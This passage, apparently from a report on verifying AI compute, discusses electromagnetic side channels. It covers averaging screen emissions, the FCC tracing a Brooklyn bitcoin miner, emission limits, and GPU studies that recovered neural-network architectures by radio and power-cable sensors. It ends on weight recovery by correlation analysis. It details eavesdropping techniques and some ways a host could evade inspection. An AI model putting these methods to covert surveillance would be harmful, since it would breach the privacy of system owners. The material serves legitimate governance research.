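A still picture therefore gives a listener 60 copies every second. Averaging one second of copies improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10·log₁₀(60) ≈ 18 dB, by the rule described earlier. The last column of the table converts this gain into distance, assuming that the signal falls off as 1/r and the noise is the same everywhere.

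| Listening time | Copies | Gain | Increase in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 12 | 11 dB | 3.5 times |
| 1 second | 60 | 18 dB | 8 times |
| 10 seconds | 600 | 28 dB | 24 times |
| 1 minute | 3,600 | 36 dB | 60 times |

These are upper limits. The full gain requires a receiver that preserves the signal's phase, meaning the position of each wave in its cycle, as Erdeljan and Kuhn's did. A receiver that records only the signal's strength loses some of the benefit when the noise is stronger than the signal. The picture must also stay the same, because any part that changes will blur.

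The copies must line up almost perfectly. If the listener's estimate of the pixel clock is wrong by one part in a million, each frame shifts by about 2.5 pixels relative to the one before, and after a second the error is nearly 150 pixels. Keeping the error within one pixel for a second requires an estimate accurate to about seven parts in a billion. No published specification is that precise, because every clock runs slightly fast or slow. Kuhn started with a rough value, compared the first frame of his recording with the last, and used the shift between them to correct his estimate.

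This sensitivity also helps the listener separate machines. Two identical computers side by side have clocks that run at slightly different speeds, so when the listener aligns the frames from one, the picture from the other drifts and averages out to a uniform grey.

### Why computation is harder to read than a screen

An eavesdropper knows almost everything about a video signal except the picture, because HDMI 1.4 allows only 64 combinations of resolution and timing, and the pixels always arrive in the same order. *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz, 2026) uses a voting machine's screen to show how to estimate the pixel clock, and hence the frequencies likely to leak, before going near the machine. *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter--Ballot Linking* (2026) applies the idea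 to Brazilian voting machines, where an eavesdropper might match voters to their ballots. Knowing the timing reduces the number of frequencies to search and later helps to reconstruct the frames.

Most computation has no such fixed timetable, and a processor rarely repeats the same work on the same data 60 times a second. Data on a network cable has a standard format, but it also usually passes only once. In *Reflecthernet*, Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026) recovered the traffic on a 100-megabit Ethernet cable from 3 m away, but they first had to add two diodes and two resistors to the cable. They then aimed a radio signal at this implant and measured how its reflection changed with the data.

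AI training is more repetitive than ordinary computation but less repetitive than a screen. It runs nearly the same sequence of operations thousands of times, with different data at each step. If an inspector could align the signals from these steps, averaging them would preserve what the steps have in common, such as their length and the order of heavy and light work, while the effects of the changing data would tend to cancel out. That would suit an inspector who wants to know what kind of work is running but has promised not to collect its contents.

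An operator's display, by contrast, might list every job, its owner and the number of processors it uses, which would answer several of an inspector's questions. But this is content, which a host has the most reason to protect, and the same display might show customers' names or details of an unreleased model. If the host agrees to disclose it, the inspector can look at the screen directly instead of picking up its emissions by radio.

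The evidence would also be easy to fake, since a host can display a false list of jobs. Many servers have no screen attached, and their operators may be in another city. Where there is a screen, simple changes to the picture can defeat the eavesdropper. Fernández and colleagues found that noise too faint for a user to notice made most of the recovered text illegible, and that a background that gradually changed shade made their method fail completely. Kuhn recommends randomising the least significant bits of each colour. The same random bits repeat in every frame, so averaging frames does not remove them.

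A receiver that an inspector brings to study processors might also pick up a display in the next office. To reduce this risk, a host could ask for a receiver with a narrow bandwidth. Van Eck found that with a bandwidth below 1 MHz, a page of text was hardly recognisable as text. Such a receiver could still capture the voltage-regulator signals described earlier, which fit into a band about 50 kHz wide. This limit would not be completely safe, since someone could record a still picture one narrow band at a time and combine the results. Turning off nearby screens during the visit would be simpler.

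## How US field agents traced a bitcoin miner by its radio noise in 2018

On 30 November 2017, agents of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, traced a radio signal to a home in Brooklyn, New York. Unlike van Eck and the codebreakers, who chose their targets in advance, the agents started with only a complaint from T-Mobile about interference in the 700 MHz band, which it used for its mobile network. The source was an Antminer S5, a computer built to mine bitcoin. A miner guesses answers to a numerical puzzle to win new coins, so it usually runs the same kind of calculation at full speed day and night.

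The FCC sent the resident a Notification of Harmful Interference dated 15 February 2018. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile's 700 MHz network stumbles over interference from bitcoin miner* quotes its main paragraph. The agents used direction finding to trace the emissions to the house, the interference stopped when the device was off, and the resident identified the device as an Antminer S5. The law firm Steptoe's *Bitcoin Captures the Attention of Yet Another Regulator* says the tenant switched it off, but Naked Security's *Broadband network plagued by wheezy old cryptomining gadget* (2018) leaves open whether the agents did. The FCC gave the resident 20 days to answer questions, including where he had bought the machine and how he would prevent further interference.

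The FCC did not know why this miner emitted so much radio noise. Steptoe suggests that someone might have replaced the loud fan and left a gap in the shielding, or set the machine to run faster than its makers intended. According to RCR Wireless' *FCC nabs residential bitcoin miner operator for apparent interference*, the S5's default operating frequency was 350 MHz, and users could easily change it. The second harmonic of a 350 MHz clock is at 700 MHz and may have caused the interference, but this is only an inference. A perfectly even square wave has no second harmonic, though real clocks are rarely perfect. Marcus Spectrum's *FM Broadcast -> 700 MHz LTE Interference Problem* describes a harmonic that did cause problems in this band, the eighth harmonic of a 98.1 MHz FM radio station, which fell at 784.8 MHz and drew an FCC complaint.

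The agents learned from the radio signal only that something in the house was emitting, and the owner told them it was a bitcoin miner. Detecting mining itself takes a closer measurement, such as one of the magnetic field leaking from the chip. The case is also limited evidence about other miners, since the agents found this one only because it interfered with a paying licence holder. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor ~ February 2018* (2018) notes that the FCC limited its finding to this device, not others of the same model.

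### Finding the direction

The simplest direction finder is an antenna that receives better from the front than from the sides. The operator turns it until the signal is strongest and draws a line on a map. A second line, from another place, crosses the first near the source. Direction finders on vehicles often compare the signal at two or more fixed antennas instead. If two antennas are a distance d apart, a wave of wavelength λ reaches one slightly before the other, with a phase difference of

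Δφ = 2π · d · sin θ / λ

where θ is the angle between the direction of the source and straight ahead. At 700 MHz the wavelength is 43 cm. With antennas 20 cm apart, a phase difference of a quarter of a cycle means that the source is about 32° to one side.

A 5° bearing error puts the line 87 m off target at 1 km, but only about 4 m off at 50 m. Agents therefore take rough bearings first and repeat them as they get closer. In a city they need many bearings, because a signal reflected off a building appears to come from that building.

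The strength of the signal also helps. Suppose an agent walks a distance Δ straight towards the source and the reading rises by g decibels. If the field follows the 1/r law, the remaining distance is

r = Δ / (10^(g/20) − 1)

If the signal rises by 6 dB over a 20 m approach, the source is about 20 m ahead. If it rises by only 1 dB, the source is still about 160 m away. This estimate does not depend on the source's strength, so the method can distinguish a weak machine nearby from a powerful one far away, which a single reading cannot do. The method is much less reliable indoors, where reflections make the field vary sharply from one spot to the next.

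Agents can do all this from the street because radio noise in the 700 MHz band, like other signals there, passes through buildings well. Mobile operators value the band partly for the same reason. Getting inside to inspect the equipment can be harder. In 2025 FCC agents located an amateur radio station by direction finding, and the FCC later accused its operator of refusing an inspection, as the amateur radio association ARRL reported in *FCC Issues Notice of Violation for Unauthorized One-Way Transmissions* (2025).

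The location of radio noise is poor evidence, on its own, that a computer is producing it. In Compliance's *FCC Issues Citation for Operation of Interference-Generating TV Antenna* describes a later case in the same band, in which agents traced interference with Verizon's network to a house in Medina, New York, and attributed it to a television antenna. The FCC's *Citation and Order* (2023) identifies surveillance devices at a Pennsylvania home as the source of interference in another case. ARRL's *FCC Cites Auto Dealership for Causing Harmful Interference to Cell Phone Site* attributes interference at a North Dakota cell site, which Verizon complained about in 2016, to a car dealer's outdoor lights.

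### Switching it off

The on/off test links a signal to a particular machine and needs no special skill. Equipment makers recommend it to their customers. Extreme Networks' *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Notice*, for example, includes the standard advice to check for interference by turning the equipment off and on.

An unrelated signal could happen to stop at the same moment as a single switch-off. An inspector can reduce this risk by repeating the test at randomly chosen moments. If an unrelated signal has an even chance of being present at each check, it has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of matching a sequence of ten on and off periods. Repetition also helps with very faint signals, because the inspector can compare the average "on" reading with the average "off" reading.

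The test is hard to apply to one machine among many. If a hundred equal machines contribute to a reading, switching one off lowers the total by 0.04 dB, too little to notice. But if the host switches off the 99 machines it has declared, an undeclared one still running should stand out. This would be a more useful test for an inspector than the one in Brooklyn. However, it would stop all the work in the hall, and the host could secretly switch off the undeclared machine too.

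A successful test shows only that something on that switch produced the signal. A host could make an empty case look like a working computer by connecting a small transmitter to the same supply. The inspector would need to look inside the case or hold a probe against the components to rule this out.

### What the law allows

In US law a computer is an unintentional radiator, a device that uses radio-frequency energy internally but is not meant to transmit it. Part 15 of the FCC's rules limits how much of that energy may escape. Class A covers business equipment, such as servers, and Class B covers home equipment. The limits in the table come from *§ 15.109 Radiated emission limits* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The last column converts the Class B limits to 10 m by the 1/r law, so the two classes can be compared.

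| Frequency (MHz) | Class A at 10 m (µV/m) | Class B at 3 m (µV/m) | Class B converted to 10 m (µV/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–88 | 90 | 100 | 30 |
| 88–216 | 150 | 150 | 45 |
| 216–960 | 210 | 200 | 60 |
| Above 960 | 300 | 500 | 150 |

Business equipment is therefore allowed to produce a field two to three and a half times as strong as home equipment is. The limits start at 30 MHz, so they do not restrict the magnetic fields of voltage regulators, which switch at a few hundred kilohertz.

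Most other countries base their limits on CISPR 32, a standard from the International Special Committee on Radio Interference. IEC's *CISPR 32:2015* (2015) gives its purpose as protecting radio services between 9 kHz and 400 GHz, and it also has Class A and Class B limits. According to emcweb's *EN 55032 Class A RE*, a guide to the European version, the average Class A limit at 3 m is 56 dB above a microvolt per metre from 1 to 3 GHz, and 60 dB from 3 to 6 GHz. These are equivalent to about 190 and 300 µV/m at 10 m. The 300 µV/m limit matches the American one, and the 190 µV/m limit is 4 dB stricter.

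Both systems measure the field in a fixed bandwidth, typically 120 kHz below 1 GHz and 1 MHz above it. Spread-spectrum clocks help equipment pass the test because less of their power falls within that bandwidth.

Under eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, anyone whose device causes harmful interference has to stop using it when the FCC says so, even if the device meets the emission limits. The regulations also acknowledge that the limits will not prevent every problem. For example, by a rough calculation, a home machine that just meets the Class B limit at 700 MHz radiates about 12 nanowatts. A cell site 100 m away, with an antenna gain of 15 dB, would receive this at about 20 dB above thermal noise if nothing stood in the way. The Brooklyn miner could therefore have caused interference without being faulty.

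The same regulations require manufacturers to test a device in the arrangement that produces the strongest emissions. An inspector could ask the host for the test results, which manufacturers do not usually publish. The results would be of limited use for quiet machines, because manufacturers do not have to report emissions more than 20 dB below the limit.

### How far away a legal machine is detectable

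The published accounts of the Brooklyn case give neither the strength of the signal nor the distance at which the agents first received it. The legal limit allows an estimate for a machine that is as noisy as a server may be. The power passing through each square metre is the square of the field strength divided by 377 ohms, the impedance of free space. Multiplying by the area of a sphere gives the total, if the machine radiates equally in all directions:

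P = (E² / 377) × 4πr² = ((3 × 10⁻⁴)² / 377) × 4π × 10² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷ watts

This is 0.3 microwatts, hundreds of thousands of times less than a typical mobile phone can transmit. At 100 m the field has fallen to 30 µV/m. An isotropic antenna, which receives equally from every direction, collects power from an effective area of λ²/4π, or about 0.0072 m² at 1 GHz. It therefore receives

P(received) = ((3 × 10⁻⁵)² / 377) × 0.0072 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts

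Engineers usually write this as −108 dBm, meaning 108 dB below one milliwatt. Thermal noise in a 1 MHz band is −114 dBm, and an ordinary receiver might add about 6 dB, which brings the noise to −108 dBm as well. So at 100 m in the open, the signal and the noise are about equally strong.

The table applies the 1/r law to other conditions.

| Conditions | Change | Distance at which signal equals noise |
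|---|---|---|
| Machine at the limit, open ground, isotropic antenna | 0 dB | 100 m |
| Directional antenna with 12 dB gain | +12 dB | 400 m |
| Walls that absorb 20 dB | −20 dB | 10 m |
| Machine 20 dB quieter than the limit | −20 dB | 10 m |
| Directional antenna, walls and quieter machine | −28 dB | 4 m |
| The same, with a bandwidth of 1 kHz | +2 dB | 130 m |

The last row applies only to a steady signal at a single frequency. Narrowing the receiver's bandwidth from 1 MHz to 1 kHz removes 99.9% of the noise and keeps all of that signal, but it would discard most of the energy from a spread-spectrum clock. With a 1 kHz bandwidth, the inspector learns little more than whether the machine is on.

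In a city, other transmitters are often a bigger obstacle than receiver noise. Urgent Communications' *T-Mobile interferes with NextWave's network, FCC finds* reports that the FCC measured T-Mobile's median signal in the 2.5 GHz band in New York at 70 to 89 dB above a microvolt per metre. The server in the example produces about 30 dB on the same scale at 100 m, so a network that strong would exceed it by 40 to 59 dB. An inspector would have to look for the server's emissions in gaps between the licensed signals.

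Ten thousand equal machines in a large facility, all emitting in the same 1 MHz band, would together be 40 dB stronger than one. That would offset both the walls and the quieter machines in the table, and bring the distance back to 100 m even with an isotropic antenna. The real figure could be much lower, because racks block one another's emissions and the machines may not all use the same frequencies. Manufacturers' tests cannot determine it, since they cover individual products, and IEC's *CISPR 32:2012* (2012) expressly excludes measurements at the place of use. An inspector would have to measure the building itself, preferably once with the machines running and once with them off.

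## Graphics processors heard from across a room

The agents in Brooklyn could find a machine by its radio noise, but its owner had to tell them what it was computing. In three later studies, researchers learned much more from graphics cards in desktop computers. With an antenna a few metres away, they worked out which website a computer was displaying and, in the most recent study, most of the structure of the neural network it was running. The same methods are much less certain to work in a hall full of AI processors.

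### Clocks that come and go

A GPU saves electricity by switching between performance levels, each with its own voltage and clock frequencies. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Graphics Peeping Unit* that an antenna can pick up these switches. When a card changes level, the radio signal from its memory clock moves to a different frequency.

In tests of three AMD cards and three NVIDIA cards, the clock that drives the processor cores was hardly detectable, while the memory clock was obvious. Horvath and colleagues also found that the memory emitted a much stronger signal than the cores on a newer NVIDIA card. AMD's RX 580 runs its memory clock at 600, 2,000 or 4,000 MHz, and there was almost no signal near 2,000 MHz until the card switched to that level.

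The set of frequencies a card uses helps to identify it. NVIDIA's GTX 1650 uses 405, 810 and 4,001 MHz, while its RTX 3060 uses 405, 810, 5,001, 7,301 and 7,501 MHz. An inspector could compare the frequencies they detect with the host's list of installed hardware. However, AMD's RX 5600 XT and RX 5700 XT share four frequencies. The listener also has to wait until a card has used enough of its frequencies to be identified.

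The timing of the switches depends on what the computer is doing. Zhan and colleagues recorded a computer opening 50 popular websites, each of which gives the GPU a different series of short jobs. They trained software on some of the recordings and tested it on others. At 6 m, the software identified the right site 93.2% of the time for a GTX 1650 and 78.3% for an RX 580 in an all-metal case, compared with 2% for guessing.

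The pattern also depends on the computer's software. For the RTX 3060, a classifier trained on recordings made under Linux did hardly better than guessing on recordings made under Windows, and vice versa. Training on both systems together solved the problem. An inspector who relied on a library of recordings might therefore have to make new ones whenever the host updated its software.

A host could stop the switching by fixing a card at one performance level. On the NVIDIA cards, this produced a more revealing signal at one eighth of the memory's data rate. The signal's strength varied with the amount of data moving in and out of memory. Accuracy on the RTX 3060 rose from 63.9% to 89.1%.

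### Six metres and a concrete wall

Zhan and colleagues counted a signal as detected if it was at least 7 dB above the noise after processing. In a computer case with a plastic side panel, all six cards were detected at more than 3 m in almost every direction. Some were detected at 6 m, the longest distance available in the researchers' office, so the true limit may be greater. An all-metal case weakened the signal in some directions, but every card was detected at 3 m or more in many others.

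A 15 cm plaster wall weakened the signal by at most 1.3 dB, and a concrete wall of the same thickness weakened it by 4.3 to 8.6 dB, depending on the card. If the field falls off as 1/r, a loss of 8.6 dB shortens the range by a factor of 2.7, so a card detectable up to 6 m away in the open would be detectable up to about 2.2 m away through the concrete.

### Gathering up a spread-spectrum clock

The memory clocks in these cards are spread-spectrum clocks. Because the sweep in frequency repeats regularly, some 30,000 to 33,000 times a second, most of the clock's power falls on a row of narrow, evenly spaced lines:

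f_n = f_c − n · f_m

Here f_c is the clock's highest frequency, f_m is the number of sweeps per second, and n counts the lines from zero. Zhan and colleagues call the lines sub-clocks. The sweep covers at least 4 MHz, so with f_m at 33 kHz there are about 121 lines. If they are equally strong, each is about 21 dB weaker than the clock would be without the sweep, and at a distance it can disappear into the noise.

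A technique called folding adds the lines together again. The receiver records for 10 milliseconds, and software measures the strength X of the signal at every frequency in steps of 100 Hz. It then adds up 120 of these values, spaced f_m apart:

S(f) = X(f) + X(f − f_m) + X(f − 2f_m) + … + X(f − 119f_m)

If f matches the clock's highest frequency, every term contains one of the lines. At most other values of f, the terms contain only noise. The listener does not know f_m exactly but can try every value between 30 and 33 kHz and keep the one that gives the highest peak. By the √N rule for averaging, 120 lines improve on a single line by roughly 10 dB.

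In one test, Zhan and colleagues put an RX 5700 in the all-metal case, about 6 m from the antenna, and made it switch regularly between two performance levels. They could see nothing in the ordinary spectrum, but the switching was clearly visible after folding.

Strong transmitters can still spoil the sum. The NVIDIA cards' 810 MHz clock, for example, spreads down into frequencies that North American television stations use. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted from each value the average of its two neighbours, which removes most of a broad signal, such as a television broadcast, and keeps the narrow lines.

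Folding can also separate two cards of the same model because their clocks run at slightly different speeds, as the clocks of two identical screens do. Zhan and colleagues placed two computers with RX 580s less than a metre apart, with the antenna 3 m from both. One computer showed a blinking cursor and the other a video. Their signals were mixed together in the ordinary spectrum, but the clocks differed by 12.6 kHz, about six parts in a million, so folding at each clock's frequency gave one record for the cursor and another for the video.

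### From websites to neural networks

Each type of layer in a neural network moves data in and out of memory in its own way. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, used these differences to study networks running on an NVIDIA RTX 2080. While a network runs, this card stays at its second-highest performance level, where the memory transfers data at 13,600 MHz. The researchers found a clear signal at one eighth of that frequency, 1,700 MHz, when the network was running and none when the computer was idle. This signal would give an inspector a simple sign that a card is working.

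Folding gives only one reading every 10 milliseconds, which is too slow to show individual layers because a GPU can run a hundred-layer network in about a tenth of a second. Liang and colleagues therefore reversed the sweep. They recorded the clock of a card of the same model as the target, worked out how its frequency changed during each sweep, and applied the opposite change to the target's signal. This concentrated the signal's energy into a band about 0.4 MHz wide, so they could filter out most of the noise and still see rapid changes.

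From 2 m away, and also through a 16 cm drywall partition, the researchers could recognise many of a neural network's layers by eye. A convolutional layer, which looks for local patterns in an image, produced an arch-shaped trace that ended in a gap. The trace's length gave clues to the layer's settings. For one input size, it was about 14,200 samples with 32 filters and about 27,500 with 64. Some other combinations of settings produced traces of nearly the same length, so the researchers suggested comparing several runs.

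The work was preliminary. It did not recover the network's weights (the numbers the network learns during training). Very short layers looked alike in the traces, and the traces were too faint to interpret when the input images were as small as 28 × 28 pixels.

### ModelSpy

Xiao and colleagues built ModelSpy, which uses a neural network to read the radio signal instead of a person reading it by eye. Their receiver, a software-defined radio with either a simple antenna or a flat panel 20 cm square, fitted in a backpack. They tuned it to 5 GHz, just below a Wi-Fi band. The memory clocks of their graphics cards ran above 6 GHz, too high for the radio to receive, but it could detect the variations caused by a neural network running on a card throughout the band from 5 to 6 GHz.

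The researchers tested five consumer cards: NVIDIA's RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. They built 2,820 different neural networks, with between 2 and 152 layers, to train and test ModelSpy. Labelling each moment of a radio recording by hand would have taken far too long, so for 2,300 of the networks they instead used a program on their own computer to log the GPU's memory traffic, which rises and falls much as the radio signal does. They trained ModelSpy first on these logs and then on radio recordings of another 260 networks. They tested it on the remaining 260, which they had not used in training.

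At 1 m, averaged over the five cards, ModelSpy correctly identified the layer type for 97.6% of the running time and 94.0% of the hyperparameters (each layer's settings, such as filter size). When it was trained on radio recordings alone, these figures were 92.5% and 86.2%.

The 97.6% figure gives more weight to long layers than to short ones. A stricter test compares the reconstructed list of layers with the true one and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to make them match. ModelSpy's lists needed about 14 corrections per 100 layers on average, and 20 for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network. Lists from an older method, designed for a sensor on the power cable, needed 49 when Xiao and colleagues applied it to the same radio recordings. The errors seem to do little practical harm. When the researchers built and trained four of the reconstructed networks, these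 networks classified images almost as accurately as the originals.

Further tests used the RTX 3060 Ti. The table gives the results, with averages over all five cards in the last row.

| Conditions | Layer type correct (share of running time) | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
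| Active Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Distance of 5 m | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Distance of 7 m | 42.3% | – |
| Trained on PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Trained on one GPU generation, tested on another | 70.5% | 68% |

Accuracy falls by half between 5 and 7 m, although the signal weakens by only 3 dB under the 1/r law. A small extra loss could therefore make the method useless at the longer distances. A signal received at 1 m could lose about 17 dB before it was as weak as at 7 m, which may explain why a wall made so little difference. A better antenna helps; in a preliminary experiment, a dish worked at more than 10 m.

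The results for unfamiliar software and hardware matter more to an inspector. PyTorch and TensorFlow are two widely used libraries for building neural networks, and the same layer can produce a different signal in each. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on both, accuracy recovered to about 95% or more. Accuracy averaged between 85.5% and 91.6% across cards of the same generation, but was lower across generations, falling to 60.3% for the worst pairing. An inspector would therefore want to train the system on the same model of processor that the host uses. A host with its own chips and private software would have to provide examples for training.

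All these tests involved inference on a single card. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor the two earlier studies tested whether training can be distinguished from inference by radio, although this is the distinction an inspector of AI facilities would most like to make.

### From one desktop to an AI hall

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the radio emissions of a data-centre AI processor from across a room. In the closest study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and told training, inference and non-AI workloads apart with 97% accuracy. This shows that the workload leaves a clear pattern in the supply current, but not how much of that pattern an antenna would receive. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024)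 covers only the power draw of a server with eight NVIDIA H100s. Any prediction for an AI hall is therefore an estimate based on desktop experiments and general physics.

Radio astronomers treat large groups of GPUs as a source of interference. CHIME, a telescope in British Columbia that observes between 400 and 800 MHz, processes its data on 256 computers with 1,024 graphics chips. The computers sit inside metal cages that weaken radio signals by about 110 dB or more (Denman, Renard and colleagues, *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME*, 2020). The telescope's successor also keeps its GPUs in a shielded room (*Overview of the Canadian Hydrogen Observatory and Radio Transient Detector (CHORD) Project*, 2026). But radio telescopes look for extremely faint signals from space, so emissions that would ruin their observations might still be too weak to be useful to an inspector.

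Several features of an AI hall would make the radio signal weaker or harder to interpret than a desktop's. Servers have metal cases and stand in metal racks beside other racks. The desktop results with an all-metal case suggest some signal would escape through ventilation holes or along cables, but probably less than from a case with a plastic panel. An inspector might get the best signal close behind an open rack, where the cables come out.

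The memory is also connected differently. The consumer cards in these studies have separate memory chips, connected to the processor by tracks on the circuit board. In processors such as the H200, the memory chips sit in stacks beside the processor in the same package, with connections only millimetres long. By Kuhn's formulas, the field from a short conductor is proportional to its length. If the connections shrink from 5 cm to 5 mm and the current stays the same, the field is 20 dB weaker, and a range of 6 m becomes 60 cm. This is only a rough guide, because stacked memory has far more connections and runs at different frequencies, and it applies only to the stacked memory. The voltage regulators remain possible sources, as do the ordinary memory modules that servers usually contain.

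A large AI model presents a further problem because it does not fit on one processor. Its owner may put successive groups of layers on different processors, or split each layer among several. Even a perfect recording of one processor would then reveal only part of the model. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the processors' signals, but leave this for future work.

Picking out a single processor from a distance would be difficult. The width of an antenna's beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so a 20 cm panel has a beam of about 0.3 radians, which is about 1.5 m wide at a distance of 5 m. That would cover two or three racks, each of which may hold dozens of processors.

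### One processor among ten thousand

If 10,000 processors in a hall emit equal, independent signals that reach the antenna equally strongly, the total is 40 dB stronger than the signal from any one of them. This makes the hall easier to detect but a single processor harder for an inspector to follow.

Moving closer helps, though less than one might hope. Imagine the 10,000 processors spread evenly over a round floor of 1,000 square metres, or ten per square metre, with the antenna in the middle and the target 1 m away. If the racks do not block one another, the power from all the processors more than 1 m away, compared with the target's, is about

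2π × 10 × ln(17.8 / 1) ≈ 180

where 17.8 m is the radius of the floor. The target is now 23 dB below the rest instead of 40 dB. In a real hall, the racks would block some of the distant signals. But the processors in the same server as the target would be just as close as the target itself, and moving the antenna nearer to the rack would do little to separate them.

Differences between clocks could help here, as they did with the two RX 580s, but folding can separate only a limited number of processors. The lines from each clock repeat every 30 to 33 kHz, and a 10-millisecond recording can distinguish frequencies about 100 Hz apart, so clocks with the same sweep rate have only about 320 distinguishable positions. The eight processors in a typical AI server would usually fall in different positions, unless they all took their timing from one shared clock. With 10,000 processors, about 30 would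 share each position. A longer recording would separate more processors, but it would also blur the rapid changes that show what each one is doing.

An inspector in a crowded hall is therefore unlikely to reconstruct a model by radio as Xiao and colleagues did. Looking for something that many processors do together is more realistic.

### Why training might stand out

Processors that train a large model usually have to stay synchronized. In the most common arrangement, each group of processors works on its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then combine their results, update the weights, and start the next step together, so a slow processor delays the rest.

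On the H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, the update produced a brief, deep dip in power. If thousands of processors update at nearly the same moment, their dips should coincide.

Consider N processors whose emitted power rises and falls by a fraction m around an average P, at the same rate f but with different starting points φᵢ:

P(total) = Σ P · [1 + m · cos(2πft + φᵢ)]

If the processors are in step, all the φᵢ are equal and the total also rises and falls by the fraction m. If the starting points are random, the variations mostly cancel and the total varies by only about m/√N. With m at 20% and 10,000 processors, the variation is 20% in step and 0.2% with random starting points. The radio waves themselves do not have to line up, because the rhythm is in their power.

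A simple receiver could detect the larger variation. Readings of noise-like power fluctuate by a fraction of about 1/√(Bτ), where B is the bandwidth and τ is the duration of each reading. For 1 MHz and 10 milliseconds, this is 1%, so a 20% swing would be obvious if the hall's emissions were well above the background noise. Having many processors in the hall hides the emissions of any single one, but it would strengthen a rhythm that they all share.

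By contrast, requests to a finished model arrive at different times and are handled by separate groups of processors, so the variations they cause should largely cancel. Two training runs in the same hall would probably have steps of different lengths. If one took 3.0 seconds per step and the other 3.4, about half a minute of recording would be enough to tell them apart.

The radio signal might not have the same shape as the power signal. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the processor to use less power during the update because it spends that time waiting for memory. But the radio signals in the desktop studies varied with memory traffic, which is heavy during the update. The radio signal could therefore peak when power use dips. This makes no difference for finding the rhythm, but an inspector could not simply reuse a detector trained on power measurements.

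A shared rhythm does not prove that the processors are training AI, because many scientific simulations, such as weather models, also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and they may run on the same processors. The inspector could ask the host to pause a declared training run and check that the rhythm stops. If another rhythm continued, the host would have to explain it. A host could try to hide a run by giving its processors meaningless work while they exchange results, but this would use more electricity and might slow the training.

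## Sensors on the chip, the cable and the network card

A sensor a few millimetres from a processor or its power cable largely avoids the interference that an antenna picks up from the rest of the hall. An inspector could use one to monitor a single machine, but the host would expose much more information. At this range, researchers have recovered the full design of neural networks and, on a small chip, some of the weights.

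### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. A busy GPU can draw 30 amperes, which would produce a field of 1.2 millitesla 5 mm from a long straight wire, more than 20 times the Earth's field. The return wires in the same cable cancel part of this field, so the real field is weaker and fades faster with distance.

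A neural network runs as a series of steps, such as a convolution followed by an activation function (a simple operation on each number). The GPU finishes each step before starting the next and is briefly idle in between, so its current drops sharply. On a plot of the magnetic field, the steps look like blocks separated by gaps. The shape of a block depends on the kind of step, and its length depends on the amount of work. The numbers in the calculation made no noticeable difference.

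The sensor took 47,000 readings a second. Maia and colleagues recorded 500 networks with between 4 and 512 steps each, and trained software to identify the step behind each reading. On an NVIDIA Titan V, the software identified the correct step for 96.8% of the readings from a separate set of 64 test networks. It recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of them, and on average its sequences needed about 12 corrections per 100 steps. It was best at identifying convolutions, which take up most of the running time, and worst at identifying short, rare steps.

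More software estimated the settings of each convolutional layer, with an average accuracy of 96–97%. Some estimates contradicted one another, so the researchers used the arithmetic of convolutions to reconcile them. The width of a layer's output follows from its settings:

s(out) = ⌊(s(in) + 2p − d(k − 1) − 1) / a⌋ + 1

s(in) is the width of the input, p the width of the blank border around it, k the width of the filter, d the spacing between the points the filter samples, and a the distance the filter moves at each step. The brackets mean rounding down. An image 224 pixels wide, with a border of 3, a filter 7 wide, a spacing of 1 and a step of 2, gives an output 112 wide. An estimate of 110 for the next layer's input would conflict with this, so the software searched for whole numbers that satisfied every such equation and were as close as possible to its estimates. The researchers built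 and trained seven networks from the results, and these copies classified images about as well as the originals.

The method transferred well between two cards of the same model. Software trained on one GTX 1080 was about 94.5% accurate on another in a different computer. Transfer between models was less reliable. In a test with six cards, accuracy on a card missing from the training data ranged from 61% to 94%, and was highest when the training data included a similar card. Adding recordings from that card raised the range to 89–97%. The researchers kept the software versions the same in these tests because an update can change the signal.

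Having several GPUs in one computer did not disrupt the measurements as long as their power cables were more than 7 mm apart, which is a great advantage over an antenna in the aisle. However, many AI servers power their GPUs through a circuit board, so there may be no separate cable to measure.

The recordings covered only inference, and the method worked only when the GPU was fairly busy. For large images, that meant processing 64 to 96 at a time. Accuracy fell below 50% when other work took up about half of the GPU's capacity. Maia and colleagues point out that training might be easier to analyse because it repeats the same steps many times, but they did not test this.

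### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

The current in a power cable is too coarse to reveal individual weights. Recovering them requires a probe on the chip itself and correlation analysis, a statistical method that Horvath and colleagues used in *Kraken*.

The method works because a chip uses a little energy whenever a stored bit changes between 0 and 1. Suppose the chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight and writes the result over a zero. The number of bits that change equals the number of 1s in the result's binary form. An eavesdropper guesses a weight, works out how many bits would change for each input, and compares these predictions with the measured signal. In the invented example below, the eavesdropper chooses between 3 and 5.

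| Input | Result if the weight is 3 | Bits changed | Result if the weight is 5 | Bits changed | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (11) | 2 | 5 (101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 9 (1001) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 4.2 |
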